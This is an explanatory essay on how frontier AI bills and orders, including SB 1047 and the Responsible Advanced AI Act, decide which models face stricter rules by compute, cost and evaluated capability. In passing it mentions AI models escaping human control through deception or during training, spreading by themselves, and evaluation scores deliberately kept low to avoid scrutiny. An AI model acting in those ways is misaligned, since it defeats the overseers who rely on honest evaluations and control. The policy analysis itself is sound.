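# How frontier AI bills decide which models face stricter rules: compute, training cost, evaluated capability and combinations of them

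## What a tier trigger is and what it can measure

Frontier AI bills are laws and proposals that impose safety duties on companies that build the most capable AI models. They usually require developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, assess models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such laws, and Illinois lawmakers approved another in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the bills through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the bills largely agree on what developers must do but disagree on which developers and models the duties should cover.

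Many of these texts sort models or developers into tiers, each with its own set of legal duties. A trigger is the test that places a model or developer in a tier. An entry trigger brings a developer under the law. An upper-tier trigger moves a developer or model already covered into a stricter tier.

A developer must be able to apply the trigger to its own model early enough to prepare for the duties that follow, and an official must be able to check the result. The trigger should also pick out the dangerous models, a requirement that is harder to combine with the other two. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a trade-off between how easy a measure is to determine and how closely it follows risk. Legislators have worked with four measures: the computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, the abilities the model shows in tests, and the size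 of the company behind it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easily confused with a speed, and CSIS wrongly describes the legal thresholds as operations "per second". Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Roughly 10,000 of these chips would have to run at that maximum rate for a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in most American bills.

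A developer can also work out the number from the design of the model. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls the standard approximation. A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process it, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters, which is where the 6 comes from.

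Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model makes a good worked example because Meta published all the figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model is dense, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters. Other models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active on each token, so such a model's advertised size can badly overstate its compute.

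A developer can estimate compute before training starts because it chooses the number of parameters and training tokens beforehand. Heim and Koessler point out that companies already do this, because large runs cost millions of dollars and need careful planning. A law can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft. Compute is also comparatively easy to verify, because a cloud company can see how much a customer used its chips without seeing the model's design or data.

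There is less agreement on which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. A recital of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The percentages date from May 2024, before the release of the first reasoning models, which use more reinforcement learning, so the totals from the two methods probably differ more today.

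Compute is only loosely related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these links is tight and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms make the proxy even weaker, since developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are shortsighted.

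*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when it answers. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more computation at inference. Heim and Koessler think deliberate evasion is hard, because for a given architecture and algorithm a developer that cuts compute also cuts capability. That seems right when the method is fixed, but all four techniques change the method.

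### Training cost and the size of the developer

Training cost is the dollar value of the compute used to train a model, calculated under whatever pricing rule the law sets. It rises with compute, so a developer can estimate it just as early, but it is also just as crude a guide to danger. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic. An auditor can check invoices and chip hours, but discounts and idle time make the dollar figure less certain than the count of operations.

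Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. As prices fall, a fixed compute threshold starts to cover smaller and poorer developers. A fixed dollar threshold has the opposite problem, because a developer can train a larger model each year without crossing it.

Developer size usually means annual revenue or development spending over a period. A company knows these figures from its accounts before it begins a training run, and auditors routinely check them. California's SB 53 uses annual revenue of $500 million. Michigan's proposed H.B. 4668 uses spending instead. According to CSIS, a developer meets the threshold if it has spent over $5 million on compute for the model and over $100 million on compute for all its models in the previous 12 months.

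A company's size provides very little information about any one of its models. Size thresholds are mainly useful for exempting companies that could not afford costly duties, and a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a very capable model and still fall below a revenue threshold. Reach could also be measured by the number of users, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But this measure cannot be applied to a new model before release, because it has no users yet.

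### Evaluated capability

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here mainly whether it could help cause severe harm. Evaluators might ask the model to find an unknown flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it, or to correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure that could produce a pathogen. They score the results and compare them with a level that someone has defined as dangerous.

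A model's evaluation score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out its full ability. Better instructions, access to tools or extra fine-tuning can raise the score. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model may therefore score low only because the evaluators did not try hard enough.

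Evaluators cannot test a model's capabilities before training because they need a model that produces answers. They can test a partly trained model at intervals, and a developer can extrapolate from smaller models, but extrapolation only forecasts the result. Any evaluation therefore requires a model that is at least partly trained and could already have been stolen. For this reason Heim and Koessler reject capability evaluations as a first filter, although they consider them a better guide to risk than compute. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, accepts compute as a workable proxy but thinks legal definitions should ideally rest on capability, with officials free to change the threshold as models improve.

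Checking the result requires access to the model, and often the developer's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit outside safety research, so independent testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a trigger of this kind. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer models still under development, and may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order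 sets no compute test and does not require developers to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot find out what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September. A developer can compare its own operation count with 10^26 without help, but it needs the government to tell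 it how its model compares with a classified benchmark.

### Two errors, and four ways to combine measures

A trigger can catch a harmless model, which wastes the developer's money and the regulator's attention, or it can miss a dangerous one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the risk of missing dangerous models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered.

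Moving a numerical threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. CSIS, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Sexton, also citing Epoch AI, reports at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. These counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps because developers do not always publish their compute and outsiders have to estimate it. On either count, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover several times as many models, regardless of how dangerous each one is.

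How much an error matters also depends on the duties the trigger imposes. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with light, reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator, and keeping more burdensome duties for more precise measures. They compare this to American environmental practice, where officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

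Legislators can also combine measures in a hybrid trigger, which takes one of four forms:

- All the measures must be met. SB 1047 would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if its training compute also cost at least $100 million.
- Any one of them suffices. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a general line at 10^26 operations and a second line, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
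- One measure creates a presumption about another. Under the EU AI Act, training compute above 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.
- One measure applies after another. Heim and Koessler propose a compute test to find the models that need scrutiny, then capability evaluations to decide which safeguards each of them needs.

A bill that applies stricter rules only to models that meet every measure exempts more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones. Applying the rules to models that meet any one measure has the opposite effect. A bill can also treat a measure as a presumption, which allows the initial classification to be corrected, or use the measures in sequence, leaving the harder one until there are fewer models to examine.

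### Where the 10^26 line came from

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order itself defines the models it targets by capability. A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security (Federal Register, 2023). The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

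Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for these reports. As a stopgap until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or above the lower biological threshold.

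President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Its capability definition lapsed with it, but the compute threshold stayed in use, and CSIS says it is still the reference point for most state bills. Even under the original order, compute determined only who had to report. To judge whether a reported model was dangerous, an official would have needed the red-team results, which are a form of capability evaluation. The same question applies to the later laws and bills, namely whether a test based on compute or cost spares a regulator from relying on capability evaluations or only moves that reliance to the upper tiers.

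## The Responsible Advanced AI Act: compute below, capability above

The Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan research and advocacy group in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 as a model bill, a full legal text that members of Congress could adopt whole or in part. No member sponsored it, although the Center's director counted around 80 meetings about it on Capitol Hill by the launch. Under the bill, a system's training compute determines whether its developer must register and test it, and its test score then determines whether the developer needs the government's permission to continue.

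The Center for AI Policy's launch announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the bill's other main parts: monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers. A new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would run the scheme. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*. He reports that the President would appoint the agency's head with the Senate's consent, and that senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI lab in the previous three years. These rules about who runs the agency matter because it could rewrite the triggers.

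### The four tiers

For its two lowest tiers, the bill gives a written definition based on capability and a number that applies "initially". The number is used in place of the definition until the agency replaces the number.

| Tier | Definition in words | Initial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Has no capability likely to create a major security risk | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
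| Medium concern | Has a small chance of developing such a capability | 10^24 operations or more in the final training run, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High concern | Has such a capability already, or is at or very near the frontier and poses threats that nobody fully understands yet | A score of 80% on any one of the listed benchmarks | Obtain permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
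| Extremely high concern | Left to the agency, which has 12 months to write it | None | Left to the agency, which has 30 months to set rules for deployment |

The medium tier is for systems that might turn out more dangerous than their developers expect. The bill's example is a system that is somewhat more powerful or somewhat harder to control than planned, and so speeds up work on bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents.

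The 10^24 threshold is one hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A dense model with about 11 billion parameters would reach it if trained on as much text as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of this size would cost roughly $700,000. The threshold counts only compute from the final training run, so a developer could apparently leave out earlier experiments and compute used to generate training data.

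A system can enter the high-concern tier by meeting the written definition or through its benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Mowshowitz cites the clause that lists the benchmarks, section 3(v)(3)(a)(ii), but does not name them. The numbering suggests that there is at least one other test alongside the list, which he also does not describe.

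The definition in words is harder to apply. Deciding whether a system is "at or very near the frontier" requires comparing it with other companies' best systems, some of which may be unreleased. The answer can also change over time, because a model at the frontier this year may be well behind it next year. The 80% score is the only part of the high-concern test described here that a company could apply without an official's judgment, because a developer can run a benchmark on its own model.

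### One system from registration to permit

A company that plans a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations falls in the medium tier before it has trained anything, and it must register a plan with the agency. The plan states the developer's name, the most compute it will use, the system's purpose, the place of training (including any cloud service) and the system's final scores on official benchmarks.

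Mowshowitz finds it odd to ask for final scores before training starts, but the request makes more sense if the scores are forecasts. Elsewhere the bill gives permit applicants credit for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and an official could judge that ability by comparing the registered scores with the real ones.

Once training begins, the company tests the system every month and reports the results. If the system reaches 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the company must report this and stop training, because the system now belongs to the high-concern tier. The threshold applies to each benchmark separately, so training must stop if the system scores 81% on one and 40% on all the others, but may continue if it scores 79% on every one.

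With monthly testing, a company may train a high-concern system for several weeks without knowing it, for example if the system scores 74% one month and 86% the next. A six-week training run may get only one test before it ends.

To resume, the company needs a training permit. It needs separate permits for the hardware, possession of the model weights (the trained parameters) and deployment. Each permit is narrow. The hardware permit covers one collection of machines, and the training permit covers one system with the features named in the application. The deployment permit covers the final version of the system for a stated set of users, and the company must apply again if it substantially changes the system or the set of users.

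A panel of three officials, chosen at random, decides each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. The bill calls these officials "AI Judges", though they are human. For a training permit they consider, among other things:

- the highest level of capability the company intends to reach, and its case that this level is safe
- whether the company has a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop, and what it will do if the system departs from the prediction, up to a full halt
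- the limits on compute and time
- the protection against outsiders gaining access and against the system escaping during training.

When reviewing deployment, the panel considers evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, and whether the company could monitor it and shut it down. The panel also considers whether the system could help with bioweapons or hacking, speed up AI development or spread by itself. It can attach conditions, such as outside audits, limits on compute or compulsory insurance.

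A company that loses can go to an appeal board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst mistake is to punish an innocent person, but here the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous system. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, is less worried and notes that a second agency official would have legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough.

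If the panel took the full 60 days, the company's chips would sit idle or be used for other work in the meantime. A developer that expected to pass 80% would therefore probably apply for its permits before it began. The stop rule would then mostly affect companies that had not expected their system to pass 80%, which fits the definition of the medium tier.

The rule also gives a developer a reason to want a low score. The bill makes it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark result to escape scrutiny, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz would make it a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application. Either way, the offence requires intent, so a company that made little effort to bring out its model's full ability would be hard to convict.

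### The tier without a definition

The bill gives few details about the extremely-high-concern tier. It lists what the agency's framework should take into account: whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether mathematical proofs show that the system is robustly aligned, and whether it is inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction, replicate by itself or speed up science enough to put national security at risk.

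For any system powerful enough to belong in this tier, Mowshowitz expects the answer to all these questions to be no, at least with current techniques. He reads the tier as a ban on deployment until someone finds a way to make such systems safe. He supports that in principle but objects that the drafters didn't specify the threshold, which the agency could set far too high or far too low. Under the timetable, the agency could also define the tier up to 18 months before writing its deployment rules. The permits for high-concern systems would presumably apply in the meantime.

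### Specialised systems and the fast track

Many specialised systems use a lot of compute but pose little of the danger the bill addresses. The bill provides a free fast-track application of under two pages for these systems. Its examples are self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, mineral exploration, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

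How much relief this gives was disputed. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather models. Mowshowitz's account of the clause falls between the two. A weather model would have an easy route, but it would still need a two-page application.

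The list sorts systems by use, but Mowshowitz would rather sort them by what the underlying model can do. If a company fine-tuned a very capable general model to recommend films, the use would be harmless, but the model would keep its other abilities. Robins sees a related gap in training. A system built only to predict supply and demand might do best by learning to forecast the whole world, and so acquire broad abilities while still being classed as narrow.

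### When models pass the benchmark

As algorithms improve, smaller and smaller models will reach the fixed score of 80%, until every new system above 10^24 operations passes at least one of the benchmarks. The medium tier will then be empty, and the compute threshold alone will determine who needs four permits. The bill's heaviest duties would fall on anyone able to spend about $700,000 on a training run.

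A system below the compute line, trained with 9 × 10^23 operations, might also score 80%, but the bill initially treats it as low-concern and doesn't require anyone to test it. A dangerous small system could therefore meet the high tier's definition in words without anyone finding out.

The bill requires the head of the agency to review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz wants the agency head to consider also whether each threshold is still necessary, because a review for adequacy mainly finds rules that are too weak, and a benchmark that every model passes needs loosening.

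Other clauses make the rules even harder to loosen. To set aside a rule that tightens a definition, a court would need clear and convincing evidence that doing so poses no major security risk, or that the agency exceeded its authority. Chilson calls this a one-way ratchet because the agency can tighten its rules easily but would struggle to "weaken or loosen" them. To narrow the high tier, the agency could not simply add a harder benchmark, because a system that passes any one test is already in that tier. It would have to delete the old benchmark or raise the pass mark or the compute threshold, and each of these loosens the rule.

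Congress would have only a limited check on the agency's rules. The agency could skip the usual waiting period for a new rule if it judged the delay a major security risk. If Congress then rejected the rule, the agency could issue another that changed one important threshold by at least 20%, and the law would count it as a different rule. For example, if Congress rejected a rule with a pass mark of 50%, the agency could apparently issue one with a pass mark of 60%. Mowshowitz, who defends much of the bill, thinks this provision should be removed.

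A threshold score that every large model passes is a flaw only if some of those models are harmless. If all of them could help someone build a bioweapon, the bill would be right to put them all in the high tier. A benchmark of general knowledge or reasoning can't show whether they could, because a model can do well on it without being useful to an attacker. A benchmark of dangerous skills would be better evidence, though such tests also have weaknesses. The choice of benchmarks therefore probably matters more than the choice of 80% as the threshold.

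### Objections to the thresholds and the permits

Mowshowitz supports permits for dangerous systems but thinks 10^24 FLOP is too low a threshold for the medium tier. The strength of his objection depends on the benchmark. As long as most medium-concern systems score below 80%, their developers only have to register and run monthly tests. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, which is to pair crude measures with light duties. A low threshold also leaves some room for better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with less compute. Once the benchmark no longer separates the more dangerous systems from the rest, neither point justifies the low threshold, and his objection becomes much stronger.

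Mowshowitz is also uneasy about how the panels would decide. They would score each application on a set of factors, such as the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans, but the bill leaves most of the criteria to the agency. A company could therefore meet every written requirement and still not get a permit, and a hostile administration could shut out newcomers or a developer it disliked. A company might also spend heavily on a system without knowing what score it needed. He would turn more of the factors into fixed requirements.

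But he does not think fixed requirements would be enough. A determined company could satisfy the letter of almost any technical rule while defeating its purpose, and rules strict enough to prevent that would burden everyone else. He accepts that officials need some discretion but objects that the bill gives them too much, with too little guidance.

The factors would be hardest to meet for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Such a developer cannot trace users, prevent later modification or shut the system down. Mowshowitz finds that an open model would fail five of the eight deployment factors outright. He concludes that in practice the high tier would have to exclude open weights, and he is content with that result. In reply to critics, Green-Lowe notes that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the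 safety rules to them fairly. Neither provision would let an open developer meet the five factors.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that stops someone from speaking or publishing without official permission, and American courts are usually very suspicious of such rules. His objection depends on treating the training or release of a model as a form of speech.

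Mowshowitz replied that Cato objects to so many bills in such terms that its warnings carry little information. That may be fair, but it doesn't settle the legal question. A better answer is that the First Amendment may protect the algorithms behind a model without protecting its weights, and that courts allow some administrative permit schemes even where speech is involved. The objection also applies much more directly to the permits than to registration and testing. If a court did find part of the bill unconstitutional, the bill includes a request, near the end, that the court amend that part to keep as much protection against major risks as the Constitution allows.

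Chilson objects more broadly that companies would need permission before they develop software, that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions and that it could halt research when a model "proves too competent". The drafters intended that last power, though Chilson describes it in hostile terms. Under both the stop rule and the permit conditions, unexpected ability is a reason to pause. Whether that seems reasonable depends mostly on how dangerous one expects such a system to be.

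### The 2025 successor

The Center published a new model bill, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. On its page *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center admits that the bill is ambitious compared with what Congress was then discussing, but calls it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect against catastrophe.

The new bill covers far fewer developers. It exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy's announcement (2025). At Heim and Koessler's price, $1 billion buys about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, roughly 1,400 times the 2024 bill's entry threshold. The comparison is inexact because the 2024 threshold applied to a single training run, while the new one applies to a developer's spending, and the announcement doesn't say over what period. Still, the change addresses the complaint that the earlier threshold was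 too low. The bill also exempts developers of narrow AI with limited applications, whereas the 2024 bill offered developers of specialised systems a shorter form.

The announcement includes no benchmark score. The 2025 bill relies on independent auditors, who would evaluate the developer and certify that its safeguards are sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. The 2024 bill would have had developers run the monthly tests themselves and government panels judge the permit applications. Under the new bill, a Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

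An auditor can switch to a harder test when the old one becomes too easy for models, without waiting for an agency to rewrite a rule. But the developer can no longer run a known benchmark to check for itself whether it has crossed the line. The 2024 bill could halt a system halfway through training, whereas the Center describes the new audit as a condition for deployment, when the finished weights already exist and could be stolen. The 2025 bill addresses that risk separately, through minimum security standards for AI data centres.

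## California SB 1047: a compute test joined to a cost test

Unlike the Responsible Advanced AI Act, California's SB 1047 nearly became law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and both houses passed it at the end of August, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September. Under the final text, whether the law covered a model depended on the compute and cost of its training run, not on test scores. Before using or releasing a covered model, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause severe harm.

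### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that went to the governor, sets two conditions for a newly trained "covered model". The model must meet both:

- Its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- That amount of computing cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud compute when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

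A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That company then became the new model's developer and took on the full set of duties.

In its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this compute figure was sensible. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous with a tiny fraction of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result.

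The bill calls copies and modified versions "covered model derivatives". These include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without fine-tuning, for example by giving them new tools. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing severe harm, but it only had to be able to shut down the ones it controlled.

The rule for fine-tuned copies contains what looks like a drafting error. As worded, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to ignore its safeguards would therefore fall outside the definition. The committee's June version counted every fine-tuned copy below the compute figure as a derivative, and the $10 million condition was added in August. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, summarised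 the final rule as requiring at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but the enrolled text makes that figure a maximum.

The error might not have mattered much in practice. The bill still required the original developer to guard against unsafe modifications and explain how its tests dealt with them. The bill also defined severe harm to include harm that the original model had "materially enabled".

### Which figures the state could change

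The full bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the two compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force until it acted.

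The two dollar amounts would rise with California's consumer price index from 2026, and only the legislature, not the agency, could change them in any other way. Nathan Calvin discusses the $10 million condition for fine-tuning in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill. He writes that the condition was meant to protect people who build on open models, because anyone who spent less would have no duties even if the agency changed the compute threshold.

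When updating the compute figures, the agency had to consider how much compute had gone into covered models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable severe harm. Identifying those models would require evaluating them, so the agency would need evaluations to set the compute threshold, even though the threshold could then be applied to other models without evaluating them.

### How the definition changed

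The 16 April 2024 version of the bill used both compute and capability to decide who had duties. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks of general performance.

This performance clause addressed a weakness of fixed compute thresholds, which miss models that use better algorithms to reach the same performance with less compute. Because the performance standard stayed at the 2024 level, the law would have covered a model trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations if it matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26.

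The April text also offered developers a way out, called the limited duty exemption. A developer qualified if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications by other people. There were two ways to qualify:

- Before training, the developer could compare the planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to be either one outside the law that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that was already exempt.
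- After training, the developer could test the model's capabilities directly.

The developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake in the comparison before training, it could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it met the normal duties.

Legislators removed the performance clause first and the exemption soon afterwards.

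| Version | Models covered | Fine-tuning | Exemption for harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Above 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as such a model from 2024 | Fine-tuned models are derivatives, with no upper limit | Yes |
| 5 June | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | No longer a derivative above 25% of the original compute | Yes |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | As on 5 June, with a compute figure the state can change from 2027 | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations | No |
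| Enrolled text, August | As on 18 June | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations if it also costs over $10 million | No |

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links the June changes to critics' concerns that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations and that the performance clause would gradually cover smaller models. Wiener gave a similar reason for the $100 million test. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said in an interview reported in Transformer's *Wiener*, adding that he wanted the bill to be "light touch".

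In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz thought it was a serious mistake to change the "or" between the definition's two tests to "and". He also thought the exemption had already solved the problem of harmless models being covered, because a developer behind the frontier only had to point to a more capable model that was already exempt.

The Assembly committee removed the exemption in the amendments it prepared for its hearing on 18 June. The committee gave two reasons. It found it confusing that developers had to judge a model before it existed, and it quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models. The committee also thought that a law based on the danger of models above a compute threshold should not fully exempt some of those models.

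The Chamber's objection was overstated, because under the April text a company could skip the early judgment, train the model under the full safeguards, and apply for the exemption after testing it. The committee's second reason is stronger, but it holds only if every model above the threshold is dangerous enough to justify the duties. The committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless".

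### Converting operations into dollars

The cost test requires a conversion from operations to money. Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40% of that rate during training (its utilisation), and rents for $2 an hour. The calculation has three steps:

1. Operations per chip-hour: 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18
2. Chip-hours needed: 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69.4 million
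3. Cost: 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations would therefore meet both conditions. If the market price fell below $1.44 per chip-hour ($100 million divided by 69.4 million chip-hours), the same training run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover the model.

The hourly price can be misleading, because newer chips do more work in an hour. With chips twice as fast, the run would need only 34.7 million chip-hours. Even at a higher price of $2.50 an hour, it would cost about $87 million and fail the cost test.

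Estimates from 2024 fell on both sides of the cost threshold. Mowshowitz cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that put the cost of a 10^26-operation training run at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. On the lower estimate, the cost test was already harder to meet than the compute test when legislators added it.

### What a developer could count or leave out

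The cost test counted only computing, not salaries, data purchases or office costs. A company had to use the average market price of computing instead of what it had paid, so it could not escape the bill's rules by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. The bill used prices from the start of training, so a fall in prices during training made no difference.

The bill doesn't define training, so developers could dispute whether abandoned runs, small experiments or the compute used to generate training data count. It defines fine-tuning only as further training of a covered model. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continued the training with 5 × 10^25, the total would pass 10^26, but it's unclear whether the second company must count both amounts.

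"Average market price" was also ambiguous. Cloud companies often charge less for a long contract than for a few hours, and a chip that nobody rents out has no market price. Cost also depends on utilisation. At 60% instead of 40%, the run in the example would cost about $93 million, so if two developers performed the same number of operations, the law might cover only the less efficient one.

These choices could matter only when the cost of a training run was near the $100 million threshold. A company that spent $500 million on a run could not reasonably assess the cost at under $100 million, and a court could reject an unreasonable assessment.

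Officials would also have had some independent evidence of compute. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and give records to the Attorney General on request. The bill defined a large cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 of the chips in the example would meet that definition and could complete a 10^26-operation run in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

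### What happens when computing gets cheaper

When a model must meet both tests, the stricter one determines coverage. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute threshold of 10^26 operations is stricter, but below $1.44 the cost threshold of $100 million is. The table uses the same chip and utilisation as the worked example.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of a 10^26 run | Compute needed to meet both tests |
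|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of this run would fall from $139 million to $100 million in about a year. After that, the compute used to train the smallest covered model would double every 2.1 years, or slightly faster with the inflation adjustment. Models just outside the law would become more capable, both because they could use more compute and because better algorithms would get more capability from the same compute.

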